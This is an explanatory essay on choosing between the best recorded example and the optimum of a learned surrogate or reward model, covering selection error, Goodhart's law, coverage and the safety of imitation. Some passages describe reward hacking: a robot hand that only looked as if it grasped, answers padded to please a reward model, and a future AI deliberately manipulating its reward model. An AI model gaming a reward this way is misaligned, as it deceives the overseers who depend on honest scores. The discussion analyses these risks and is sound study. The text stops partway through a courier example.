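# Picking the best example in the data or optimising a learned model of the objective

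## Two ways to choose from labelled data, and how each goes wrong

A bakery has baked bread to 100 recipes. For each one, it recorded the amounts of flour, water, salt and yeast, how long the dough proved, and the average mark from a panel of tasters. It must now choose one recipe for all its shops, with no time for more trials. It could choose the recipe with the highest mark. Or it could fit a statistical model to the 100 records, use the model to predict the marks of thousands of recipes that nobody has baked, and pick the one with the highest prediction.

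The same choice comes up wherever people keep a record of past actions and their scores. Chemists have compounds and laboratory measurements, hospitals have treatments and recoveries, and companies that train language models have written answers and people's ratings of them. Repeating the best recorded action means using one that somebody has already tried, but it rules out finding a better one. Searching a model can find an action better than any in the record, but it can also pick one that the model badly overrates, because the search ranks actions by their predictions alone and an overrated action can have the same high prediction as a good one.

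The true objective is what the decision-maker really wants, which for the bakery is that customers enjoy the bread over months of eating it. It is a function *f* that gives every action *a* a true value *f*(*a*), and nobody observes it directly. People instead observe a proxy objective, a measurable score that stands in for *f*, which for the bakery is the panel's mark. The proxy score recorded for a past action is that action's label, *y*(*a*). Labels may contain noise, since other tasters on another day would have given a slightly different mark. The action space is the set of all actions that someone could choose. Its size is *K*, and *n* is the number of labelled examples. For the bakery, *n* is 100 and *K* is the number of recipes that differ enough to matter, which is enormous.

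Picking the best observed example means choosing the action with the highest label among the *n* labelled actions. Optimising a learned model means fitting a function f̂ to the labelled data to predict the score of any action in the action space 𝒜, labelled or not, and then choosing the action with the highest predicted score. This action is called the learned-model optimum.

$$a_{\text{observed}}=\underset{a\in\{a_1,\dots,a_n\}}{\arg\max}\; y(a)\qquad\qquad a_{\text{model}}=\underset{a\in\mathcal A}{\arg\max}\;\hat f(a)$$

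Engineers who design molecules or materials call the learned model a surrogate, and people who train language models call it a reward model. In many problems the right action also depends on the situation, such as the patient or a user's question. The decision-maker then needs a policy, which is a rule that assigns each situation an action or a set of probabilities over actions. The bakery's problem has only one situation, which keeps the arithmetic below simple.

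### The label gap and the model gap

When the score goes up but the result gets worse, the fault may lie in either of two places, and people often confuse them.

The label gap is the difference between an action's true value and its label. Part of it is noise, which shrinks if the bakery hires more tasters. The rest comes from a score that measures the wrong thing, and hiring more tasters doesn't reduce this part. For example, tasters take only one bite, and a sweet loaf may do better in one bite than it does over a week of sandwiches.

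The model gap is the difference between the label an action would get and the score the model predicts for it. It arises because there are few records, the formula is too simple to match the real relationship, or the fitting procedure pulls estimates towards the average where it has little data. The bakery can measure this gap for a recipe in the record by comparing the prediction with the mark, but it can't do so for a recipe that nobody has baked.

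The error that matters for a choice is the sum of the two:

$$\hat f(a)-f(a)=\underbrace{\big[\hat f(a)-y(a)\big]}_{\text{model gap}}+\underbrace{\big[y(a)-f(a)\big]}_{\text{label gap}}$$

Picking the best observed example involves no prediction, so only the label gap can hurt it. Optimising the model brings in both. The model learns from the labels, so whatever is systematically wrong with them goes into the model too, and it adds mistakes of its own. (It does have one thing in its favour even here: a fit that pools many labels averages away some of their noise.)

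Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the model gap on its own in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They tested what happens when a language model's outputs are optimised increasingly hard for a high score from a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of the humans and trained smaller reward models on its labels. The gold model's labels are correct by definition in this set-up, so any failure comes from the model gap. They list the mismatch between labels and what people intend as a separate problem, which their experiments leave out. As an example, they cite a robot hand from earlier research that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The raters had scored how the grasp looked, so a perfect model of their ratings would have had the same fault.

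In the reverse case, the labels are perfect and the model alone causes the bad choice. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a simple example in which the action is a single number *t* between 0 and 1. Its true value rises linearly from zero at *t* = 0 to a peak at *t*₀, then falls linearly to zero at *t* = 1. The labels have no noise, and the data are unlimited and spread evenly over the whole range. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin, and the best fit has slope (1 + *t*₀)/2 times the height of the peak. Because this slope is positive, the line's maximum is at *t* = 1, where the true value is zero.

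If the peak is at *t*₀ = 0.99 with height 1, the model predicts 0.995 for an action whose true value is 0. Yet the model is good by the usual standards, with a mean squared error of about 0.003, and it accounts for 96 per cent of the variation in the labels. Picking the best of 100 randomly placed examples instead would give a true value of about 0.99 on average.

A value that drops sharply in the last hundredth of the range is contrived, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge. They needed the sharp drop because their example has only one input. With many inputs, there is far more room for small regions where a model overestimates the value, and the drops need not be steep. In a more realistic test, they simulated assigning refugees to cities to maximise employment, and built the data so that no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method fits a model of employment, optimises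 the assignment against it, and then uses a model to estimate the gain. It gave estimated improvements of around 60 per cent, while published studies of the same problem had reported 22 to 75 per cent. The simulation shows that a model's estimate of the gain from an assignment it was used to choose is very weak evidence, but it doesn't show that the published gains were false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their critique, one of the research groups produced new estimates that don't depend on a model, and these did establish gains.

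A natural defence is to split the data, fit one model to each part, and use the second to evaluate the option chosen with the first. This removes errors caused by chance in a particular sample, but not errors that both models share. For example, two straight lines fitted to two halves of the data above would both have their maximum at *t* = 1. Most researchers don't do even this much. Bastani and colleagues looked at 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from a policy chosen by optimising a model. They found that 53 measured the gain with a model, and 35 of those used the same model they had optimised.

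Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model is safe to optimise. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, study searches over chemical and engineering designs, where *f* is the result of a costly experiment. They prove that a surrogate can explain arbitrarily close to all of the variation and still rank the worst possible candidate first, and that a surrogate with very poor average accuracy can rank the best candidate first. To be safe to optimise, a model must never rank a clearly worse action above a clearly better one, and a failure of this kind at a single point barely changes the average error. In their tests of 432 fitted surrogates, the rank correlation between the share of variation a model explained and how well its picks did fell as low as 0.33.

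### Selection error

Even if every label is right on average, the highest label tends to overstate the recipe's true value. The panel marks some loaves too high and others too low, and over many loaves these errors cancel. But a recipe can reach the top of the list because it is good, because the panel marked it too high, or both. Equally good recipes that the panel marked too low are further down, so choosing the highest label favours positive errors.

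This overestimate is selection error. Auction theorists call it the winner's curse, because the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overvalued the goods. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave it that paper's name in decision analysis. The paper's simplest illustration, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each one with an unbiased error of standard deviation 1 and picks the highest estimate. On average that estimate is 0.85, so the analyst can expect the chosen option to be worth 0.85 less than estimated. With thirty such options, the expected gap would be about 2.

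The error shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because the best option then tends to have the highest estimate. It shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced a faulty column of simulation results. When the three true values are 1 apart (one standard deviation of the estimating error), the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time, and the corrected expected disappointment is 0.54, up from 0.22. When they are 2 apart, the correction raises the expected disappointment from 0.05 to 0.21.

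A decision-maker can be disappointed without having chosen badly. With three worthless options, the decision-maker expects 0.85 and gets zero, but loses nothing by the choice because no option was better. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on picking the best treatment in a randomised experiment, separates two measures that share a name in the literature: how far the winning estimate lies above the true value of the option picked, and how far it lies above the value of the truly best option. The difference is the regret, the value lost by picking the wrong option. The bakery wants the recipe with the highest true value, so the size of the disappointment is a side issue. A method that greatly overestimates the value of its pick may still find a better recipe than one that overestimates it only slightly.

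One formula covers both ways of choosing if true values and errors are independent and normally distributed. We measure true values from their average, and write *s* for their spread (standard deviation) and *e* for the spread of the errors. The score is the true value plus the error, so its spread is √(*s*² + *e*²), and its correlation with the true value is ρ = *s*/√(*s*² + *e*²). We then take the highest of *m* scores.

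1. Write *z*(*m*) for the expected maximum of *m* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 2.51 for 100 draws and 3.85 for 10,000. The highest score is then, on average, *z*(*m*) × √(*s*² + *e*²).
2. Only a part of any score reflects true value. Gao and colleagues give the rule for this case: the expected true value is the score multiplied by *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²), which is ρ². The remaining share is luck.
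3. Multiplying the two gives the expected true value of the pick:

$$\mathbb E[f(\text{pick})]=s\times\rho\times z(m)$$

The formula's three factors reflect how much actions differ, how well the score tracks the truth (ρ), and how many actions the search compares (*m*). Picking the best observed example usually gives a better ρ, while optimising a model can give a far larger *m*.

### The two ways compared in numbers

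The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose the true values have spread *s* = 1 and the 100 marks contain noise of 0.5. The model searches 10,000 recipes, and its error is its total distance from the true objective, including both the label gap and the model gap.

| Way of choosing | Actions compared | Spread of error | ρ | Score of the pick | True value of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
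| Best observed example | 100 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| Learned model | 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 5.45 | 2.72 |
| Learned model | 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.58 | 6.63 | 2.24 |
| Learned model | 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.45 | 8.61 | 1.72 |

When the model's error is 1, twice the error in a label, optimising the model still gives customers better bread than picking the best recorded recipe. This is true even though the model's chosen recipe has a predicted quality of 5.45 and a true quality of 2.72, a much bigger shortfall than the 0.56 for the best recorded recipe. When the model's error is 2, optimising it gives clearly worse bread. The two methods break even at an error near 1.4, so under these assumptions a hundredfold wider search makes up for a model error nearly three times the noise in a label.

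With perfect knowledge, the bakery would get 2.51 by choosing from its 100 recipes and 3.85 by choosing from the 10,000. Picking the best observed example falls short of 3.85 because noise in the marks lowers the result by about a quarter of a point, and being limited to the 100 recorded recipes lowers it by another 1.34.

Two of the assumptions favour the model. The example treats the 100 recorded recipes as a random sample of all recipes, when in practice experienced bakers wrote them. If the recorded recipes are on average half a point better than the rest, the best observed example is worth 2.74 and the model with an error of 1 no longer does better. The example also treats the model's errors as independent from one recipe to the next. Real models make similar errors about similar recipes, so 10,000 variations on a few basic recipes amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent draws.

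The table shows no overoptimisation, where further optimisation raises the proxy or predicted score while the true objective falls. The model with an error of 2 does worse than the best observed example, but searching less would make its result worse still. Its pick from 100 recipes would be worth 1.12. Since *z*(*m*) always grows with *m*, more search never lowers the expected true value here, whatever the size of the error, though the gain is smaller than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues observe the same about their rule. In their experiments the gold score rose and then fell, so they conclude that something other than independent normal error had to be involved. *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) reaches the same result for normal errors by considering only the actions with the highest scores. As this top slice gets thinner, the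 expected true value keeps rising, while the correlation between score and true value within the slice falls very slowly towards zero.

For the pick's true value to decline, the errors must either have heavy tails, so that huge ones are much more common than in a normal distribution, or be larger where the data are thin. To illustrate the second case, suppose the 10,000 recipes in the table all resemble recorded ones, and the model's error on them is 1. The bakery then adds another 10,000 recipes that resemble nothing in the record. These are equally good on average, but the model's error on them is 3. Their predictions scatter more widely, so the top prediction almost always belongs to one of them. The pick's predicted score rises from 5.45 to about 12.2, while its true value falls from 2.72 to about 1.2.

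Selection error on its own has a standard correction. Smith and Winkler propose starting from a prior belief about how much the options differ, then pulling each estimate towards the average in proportion to its unreliability. In the illustration, this means multiplying each mark by ρ², which is 0.8. The top mark of 2.80 becomes 2.24, exactly what the bakery should expect. If all marks are equally noisy, the correction fixes the forecast but doesn't change the order of the recipes. If some are noisier than others, it can also change which recipe is chosen. A recipe with a mark of 3.2 from a single taster, with noise of 1, shrinks to 1.6 and drops behind one with a mark of 2.8 from a full panel. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician who found the same effect independently and co-wrote a 2007 paper on it recalls that both papers used this kind of hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

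To apply the cure, the bakery needs to know how large the errors are. It can easily estimate a tasting panel's errors by serving the same loaf twice and comparing the marks. It can't check a model's predictions about recipes unlike any in the record, because nobody has marks for those recipes.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Overoptimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split the law into four mechanisms, and the two ways of choosing are not equally vulnerable to them.

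**Regressional** Goodhart is another name for selection error. The score equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it the most basic of the four forms and impossible to avoid, because every inexact measure has it. It affects both ways of choosing, each in proportion to its own error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay about agents that are part of the world they act in, treats it as the easiest form to overcome and recommends the Bayesian shrinkage just described.

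**Extremal** Goodhart occurs when a search for high scores leads out of the region where the score and the goal were correlated. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In the first, model insufficiency, the learned relationship is an approximation that is good enough for ordinary cases but fails at the extremes. For example, if wetter dough always made better bread in the bakery's records, a simple formula fitted to them will predict the best bread from dough that is far too wet. In the second, the relationship itself changes past some point. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

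Picking the best observed example avoids model insufficiency because it uses no learned model. It can still fail through a change of regime if the data already contain an action extreme enough to break the measure, and such an action is most likely to be among the highest-scoring examples. But it can't select an action more extreme than any in the data. Optimising a learned model has no such limit, and Gao and colleagues expected that extremal Goodhart explained most of the fall in true score that they measured. *Embedded Agency* reduces the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolating among known points and extrapolating beyond them.

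**Causal** Goodhart comes from acting on the world, whereas the first two kinds need only a choice among existing things. If a feature correlates with success because both have a common cause, producing the feature alone achieves nothing. In an example from Gao and colleagues, raters prefer informative answers, which tend to be long. A reward model may therefore learn to give longer answers higher scores, and optimising against it then produces padding.

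Copying a recorded action gives a good deal of protection here, because it copies the whole action. A bakery that repeats its best loaf, or a company that reuses its best answer, reproduces the common cause along with the feature, even if nobody knows which is which. A search over a model can increase one feature and leave the rest unchanged, which breaks the link between that feature and the outcome. Copying doesn't protect against causes outside the action. If the best loaf was baked in the one week when the oven was newly repaired, repeating the recipe elsewhere won't earn the same mark, and a model trained on the same records will be wrong in the same way.

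**Adversarial** Goodhart involves other agents with aims of their own. A baker who wants his recipe adopted, and knows the panel has a sweet tooth, can add sugar. Manheim and Garrabrant also include in this category the "cobra effect", named after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Gamed labels harm both ways of choosing, and may well harm picking the highest label more, since a single planted record is enough to win. Picking the best observed example does avoid manipulation that begins after the data is collected. An AI system being trained to score well on a reward model might one day manipulate that model deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought the models they used in 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned against extending their measured trends to models capable of it.

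The four often occur together, but the normal-error formula describes only the regressional one. Later mathematical work relaxes the formula's assumptions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang still assume that the error is independent of the goal, but they vary the shape of the error's distribution. This lets them distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the independence assumption, which matters in practice because a model's errors are seldom unrelated to what it is scoring.

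### Coverage

Much of the above depends on coverage, which is how well the data represent the actions that a good policy would choose. Coverage is a narrower idea than the amount or variety of data. If the best bread is made of wheat, a record of 10,000 rye loaves doesn't cover it.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a definition that is standard in the theory of learning from fixed data. Let π\* be a good policy and let π_data give the probability with which each action turns up in the data. The coverage coefficient is the expected ratio of the good policy's probabilities to the data's, with the expectation taken over the actions that the good policy chooses:

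$$C=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a)}\right]$$

When there are many situations, the coefficient has a value for each one. If the data come from the good policy itself, every ratio is 1 and so is *C*. If the good policy divides its choices evenly among ten recipes, and each makes up 2 per cent of the data, every ratio is 0.10/0.02 and *C* is 5. If the good policy always chooses one recipe, and that recipe makes up 1 per cent of the data, *C* is 100. If the data could never contain that recipe, *C* is infinite. A larger coefficient therefore means poorer coverage.

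The coefficient earns its place because it limits what anyone can do with an imperfect model. Let ε be the model's typical error, the root of its mean squared distance from the true objective over actions drawn as the data were. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method of choosing by such a model, and any *C* of at least 16 that the problem allows, there are cases in which the method falls short of the good policy by at least

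$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The reason is that an average over the data gives little information about actions that are rare in the data. With *C* = 100 and ε = 0.1, the model may be right about 99 per cent of the data and wrong by 1 about the 1 per cent that the good policy would choose, and still have the same average error. The bound in that case is 0.25, on a scale where the best action might be worth 1. More computing power doesn't help, because further searching only queries the model again and can't supply the missing information about the true objective.

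Poor coverage also hurts someone who picks the best observed example, because the right choice may not be in the data. If the right recipe makes up 1 per cent of what bakers try, a record of 100 trials has about a 37 per cent chance of missing it.

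## The case for picking the best example already observed

Somebody has already tried the best observed example and scored the result, which is evidence that a prediction lacks. The bakery chooses only among the 100 recipes in its record, so it can't pick one that nobody has baked, however promising it looks. This rules out mistakes caused by the model gap, though the label gap can still lead the bakery to a bad choice.

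The record also reflects a lot of judgement that the scores don't capture. Bakers don't sweeten dough with antifreeze, although it tastes sweet, so the panel's mark sheet doesn't include a check for poison. A rule that can only repeat what bakers did avoids antifreeze without anybody having to prohibit it. A search over all possible ingredients could select it, because the search is guided only by the mark sheet.

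### Scalpel, laser or acid

In *If I were a well-intentioned AI*, a 2020 series of Alignment Forum posts, Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI that means well but doesn't know exactly what people want. In one post, its task is to cure cancer. It has seen examples of surgeons cutting out growths, each scored by roughly how many cancerous cells remained. The AI can cut with a scalpel, as the surgeons did, or with a laser, which removes the growth much more effectively. It can also dissolve the patient in acid, which removes the cancerous cells more effectively still.

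An AI that copies the surgeons uses the scalpel, and if it also has the scores, it can copy the best operations. It doesn't use the acid, even if nobody has specified that the patient should survive.

The label gap alone is enough to give the acid the best score, since the score counts cancerous cells and acid leaves none. In the recorded operations, a low cell count goes with a healthy patient because surgeons performed every operation and wanted their patients to live. Among those operations, the score therefore tracks survival even though it doesn't measure it.

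Copying rules out the laser as well as the acid, because neither is in the record. At best, the AI can combine the best features of the operations it has seen. Armstrong treats copying as a safe base from which to explore, and to reach the laser he suggests looking at what else went with high scores. Patients with high scores tended to survive, to thank the surgeon and, because they lived longer, to pay more tax and develop dementia more often. If the AI looks for a high score while keeping this whole pattern roughly intact, it rejects the acid and accepts the laser. But it also keeps the bad parts of the pattern, and would make sure that patients still got dementia at the usual rate. If it keeps to the pattern too strictly, it will go back to using the scalpel.

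Armstrong's method needs follow-up data on the patients. Someone who has only the scores can't tell the laser from the acid, so they can rule out the acid only by giving up the laser too.

### How far the pick can stray from ordinary behaviour

The safety in this example has a simple mathematical form. Suppose each of the *n* records is an independent draw from ordinary behaviour, in which action *a* has probability π_data(*a*).

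1. The rule can pick *a* only if *a* is somewhere in the record.
2. Each record has probability π_data(*a*) of containing *a*. The probability that at least one of them does is no more than the sum of these, which is *n* × π_data(*a*).
3. So the rule picks *a* with at most *n* times its ordinary probability, and the same goes for any group of actions.

The same argument applies to harm. Let *h*(*a*) ≥ 0 be the harm that action *a* does. The pick is one of the *n* recorded actions, so its harm is at most their total harm, which averages *n* times the harm of one ordinary action.

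$$\Pr(a_{\text{observed}}=a)\le n\,\pi_{\text{data}}(a)\qquad\qquad \mathbb E\big[h(a_{\text{observed}})\big]\le n\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}\big[h(a)\big]$$

If one recipe in 10,000 makes people ill, a bakery that picks the top-scoring recipe from 100 records has at most a 1 per cent chance of choosing a harmful one. This bound doesn't depend on the scores, so it holds even if they are useless or someone designed them to mislead. If tasters always gave harmful recipes the top score, the chance would be 0.995 per cent, so the bound is nearly exact in the worst case. If their scores were unrelated to harm, the chance would be 0.01 per cent. Optimising a learned model has no such bound, because the search can choose an action that ordinary behaviour would never produce.

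The bound covers the worst case. To measure how far the rule moves from ordinary behaviour on average, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each action the rule might pick, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the rule makes it than ordinary behaviour does, then average over the picks. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Let *u* be the share of ordinary actions that score below a given action. For that action to win, one draw must land on it and the other *n* − 1 must score lower, so the rule makes it *n* × *u*^(*n*−1) times as likely as before. The average of ln *u* over the winners is −1/*n*, which gives

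$$D=\ln n+(n-1)\times\Big(-\frac1n\Big)=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For *n* = 100, the divergence is about 3.6 nats. OpenAI compares this with taking the first draw that falls inside a chosen subset, which has a divergence equal to minus the logarithm of the subset's probability. By that measure, picking the best of 100 recipes departs from ordinary baking about as much as picking at random from the best 2.7 per cent.

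OpenAI applies the measure to best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* fresh candidates and keeps the one a learned model rates highest. In its work with models of the GPT-3 generation, on tasks such as summarising text, training against a reward model typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-*n* sampling reaches 10 nats only when *n* is about 60,000. Next to that, 3.6 nats looks modest, though the comparison is rough because OpenAI warns that nats aren't equivalent across methods.

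The harm bound holds even if the records are not independent, as long as each record on its own is typical of ordinary behaviour. The divergence formula does require independence, as well as an action space so fine-grained that no single action has a noticeable probability. If bakers keep returning to the same few recipes, the true divergence is smaller than the formula gives.

Both also assume that ordinary behaviour is tolerable, and that repeating an action has the same effect as doing it the first time. The second assumption is doubtful when the bakery plans to use one recipe in all its shops. In ordinary baking, a bad recipe makes a few customers ill on one day. If the bakery picks that recipe for every shop, customers fall ill in all of them at once. The expected number of ill customers still stays within the bound, but the calculation leaves out the added harm of ten thousand people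 falling ill together in a town whose hospital can treat only ten.

A longer record also gives a better pick but weakens the guarantee. With a million records, the upper bound on the probability of choosing the one-in-10,000 recipe is 100, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

### Copying everyone and copying the best

Most published arguments that imitation is safe are about copying everyone, which means reproducing what people do as often as they do it, including mediocre work. Copying the best uses the score to make some actions more common than they are in the data. The arguments for copying everyone apply to copying the best only if the selection is mild or the best actions are as harmless as the rest.

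*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by Cohen and Hutter, makes the largest claim, that a very advanced system trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and training strongly favours good imitation. They also answer six counterarguments, most of which involve part of the learned program pursuing its own ends and taking over the rest.

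One of the six bears directly on copying the best. The researcher David Krueger pointed out that doing a task optimally is often a simpler idea than doing it as a human would, so a system that has seen only excellent examples might learn to do the task optimally, by means no human would use. Cohen and Hutter reply that in a full dataset people act like people in almost every context, and that a model which is human in most contexts and optimal in a few would be a strangely complicated explanation of that data. They accept that this reply doesn't apply to a dataset made up only of optimally planned actions, but they doubt that anyone could build one, since people generally can't recognise which actions are optimal.

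Filtering by score moves the data in that direction, but even the top quarter of human operations is still human work. The second half of Cohen and Hutter's answer therefore applies, since even very thorough human work is easy to tell from a plan that first seizes control of everything to ensure success. So the argument probably holds for moderately filtered human data, but it is much less reassuring when the examples come from machines.

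Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove a narrower result about copying everyone. They want events that would be unlikely under the demonstrator to stay unlikely under the imitator, even in a world that never resets after a mistake. Their imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator hands the decision back to the demonstrator.

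In a toy test, the imitator took over from a travel agent choosing restaurants for three clients, who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, the imitator requested help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left.

The guarantee is much weaker than the *n*-times bound. As an event becomes rarer under the demonstrator, the limit on its probability under the imitator falls very slowly, only as a power of a logarithm. The proof also assumes that the true demonstrator is among the models the imitator considers, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. But unlike the *n*-times bound, the guarantee applies to an imitator that learns a policy and can act in situations it has never seen.

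Paul Christiano, who worked on training language models from human feedback at OpenAI, gives the simplest version of the argument in online comments. He writes that an imitator won't deliberately produce actions that the demonstrator wouldn't, while a system trained for reward may find creative and harmful ways to get it. He doubts that this is what most people mean when they call imitation safer, and he isn't persuaded by the other arguments he has seen.

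### Filtered imitation

A hospital never sees exactly the same patient twice, so the rule "repeat the best recorded action" doesn't determine how to treat a new patient. Filtered imitation extends the rule to new situations by keeping only the best-scoring records and training a policy to predict which action they would show in a given situation.

The difficulty is in deciding what counts as best. Patients with small, early tumours do well under almost any surgeon, so the highest scores overall would mostly come from easy cases. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *BAIL*, short for Best-Action Imitation Learning, compare each result with the best that seemed possible from the same starting point. Their method has three steps:

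1. Train a neural network to estimate an "upper envelope" of the data. For each situation, it gives a value just above the recorded returns, where a return is the total of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less. Training penalises an estimate 1,000 times more heavily for falling below a recorded return than for lying above it.
2. Keep the actions whose returns come close to the envelope. Chen and colleagues set the cut-off so that 25 per cent of the data remain.
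3. Train a policy to imitate the actions that remain.

The envelope is a learned model, but the method uses it only to sort actions that were actually taken. If the envelope is wrong, the filter may keep a mediocre action or discard a good one, but it can't select an action that nobody tried.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking robots, using 22 datasets recorded while other programs were still learning to walk, so they mixed good and bad attempts. On each dataset, every method within 10 per cent of the top score counted as a winner. *BAIL* won on 20 datasets, and its closest rival, BCQ, won on 8. BCQ optimises a learned model of long-run reward but considers only actions similar to those in the data. On average, *BAIL* scored 42 per cent higher than BCQ and about twice as high as plain imitation of the whole dataset. Keeping the actions with the highest returns, without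 the envelope, did much worse.

These results show that copying the best examples can beat both copying all of them and a cautious form of optimisation, at least when the data are of mixed quality. On 40 other datasets, each recorded from one fixed policy, plain imitation did best overall, because filtering helps little when all the examples are about equally good. The method also assumes a deterministic world, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The simulated robots meet that assumption, but in a hospital the same treatment can have different results, so a high score may only mean that the patient was lucky.

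If the policy reproduced the kept quarter of the data perfectly, it would have a guarantee much like the earlier one, with 4 in place of *n*, because no pairing of situation and action can make up more than four times as large a share of the kept data as of the whole record. But a trained policy is never a perfect copy. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that training always leaves systematic deviations from its objective, however well people specify it. The model may be unable to represent the right answer, the data are finite, and the training procedure may not find the best fit. A policy trained to imitate the best operations can therefore make a cut that no surgeon in the record made.

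Small errors also add up over a sequence of actions, because each one can put the copy in a situation the record hardly covers, where it is more likely to make another. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier result that, with plain imitation, a copy that errs at a rate ε in the situations the demonstrator meets can have an error rate as high as *T*²ε over an episode of *T* steps. Doubling the length of the task quadruples this limit.

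A defender can fairly answer that these errors are less dangerous than a reward model's errors. Optimising a learned reward model searches for the actions where the model is most wrong and then takes them. The copy is trained to stay close to recorded actions, and no later step searches for its errors. It loses the strict guarantee that only tried actions can be chosen, but it keeps most of the protection that the guarantee was meant to provide.

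### When the record already contains a cheat

Suppose that one surgeon in the record removed far more tissue than was safe. No cancerous cells remained, so the score was perfect, but the patient died a month later. The rule picks this operation because the score is flawed. Choosing only among operations that were actually performed and scored doesn't prevent this.

Defenders reply that if such operations are rare in ordinary practice, the *n*-times bound keeps them rare among picks. A model trained on the same record would also learn that removing more tissue raises the score, and a search could take this further than any surgeon did. The hospital can check the pick because it is a past operation on a named patient, and a phone call would reveal the death, whereas the learned model's optimum has no history to look up.

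Copying a group of top examples also reduces the influence of a rare cheat. If one record in a dataset of 10,000 is a cheat and has the highest score, picking the top record always selects it. A policy that imitates the top 1 per cent copies 100 records, so it would cheat about once in 100 cases. Quantilisers, which choose at random from the top fraction of ordinary actions, rely on the same effect.

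These replies weaken as cheating becomes more common. If 5 per cent of examples are cheats, a record of 100 has a 99.4 per cent chance of containing at least one. In a large record, cheats would fill the whole top 1 per cent, and dilution would not help. Such rates are plausible when the people or programs that produced the data knew how they were scored and gained from raising the score, as sales staff on commission do. They have then already optimised their "ordinary" behaviour against the proxy, so staying close to it no longer protects against cheating. Checking the pick still works, but only if the checker can recognise the cheat.

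### The ceiling

A method that picks from the record can do no better than the best action in it. In the earlier bakery example, this limit hurt the result more than the noise in the marks did.

Filtered imitation relaxes the limit slightly. One surgeon may be best at lung operations and another at liver operations, and a policy that copies each at what they do best can outperform both over a year. It still can't discover a technique that appears nowhere in the data.

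The stronger reply is that we can add to the data. Chen and colleagues describe a cycle in which a method learns from the data it has, uses the result to collect new data by trying new things, and then learns again. Surgeons would first test the laser in a few careful trials and adopt it only after seeing how those patients fared. The acid would be rejected at the first trial, or earlier, when someone reviewed the proposal. No action is chosen on a prediction alone, but this approach requires time, money and failures that are acceptable. The bakery has no time for more trials. Somebody also has to decide what to try, and if good new actions are rare, random trials will seldom find them.

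Christiano's objection applies when the ceiling on imitation's performance is too low for people to accept. He thinks imitation is probably not safer than training on human feedback at the same level of usefulness, though he calls the question complicated and says he is uncertain. If a copy isn't useful enough, people will make up the difference some other way, such as by using a larger model, which also brings risks. He would rather train a system on an overseer's judgement of each proposed action, with no reward for the action's results. He thinks this is about as risky as imitation and much more likely to perform well enough to compete.

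## The case for optimising a learned model

A learned model can find better actions than any in the data. It also averages out the label noise that remains when you pick the single highest-labelled example, and it can combine the good parts of different examples.

Averaging helps even when the bakery is only choosing among recipes it has already baked. Suppose it baked ten recipes ten times each, the recipes' true values have a spread of 0.5, and each mark contains noise of 1. The recipe with the single highest mark is on average worth about 0.5 more than a typical recipe. If the bakery instead averages each recipe's ten marks and picks the highest average, the expected gain is 0.65, compared with 0.77 for always picking the best recipe. Averaging is about the simplest model there is, and regression does the same job for recipes that are similar but not identical. The bakery can use regression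 just to re-score the recipes it has already baked.

Optimising a learned model can also lead to a choice only slightly different from the recorded examples. If dough that proved for one, two and four hours got marks of 5, 7 and 5, a parabola through the three points peaks at two and a half hours, with a predicted mark of 7.25. That proving time is untested, but it lies between times in the record, so the prediction is much safer than one about dough far wetter than any in the record.

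### Combining two half-good routes

A courier drives from a depot to a hospital over a bridge. The courier can take a north or south road to the bridge, and another north or south road from there to the hospital. The log contains two trips.

| Route | Depot to bridge | Bridge to hospital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, then north | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |
| South, then south | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
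| North, then south (never driven) | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes, predicted |

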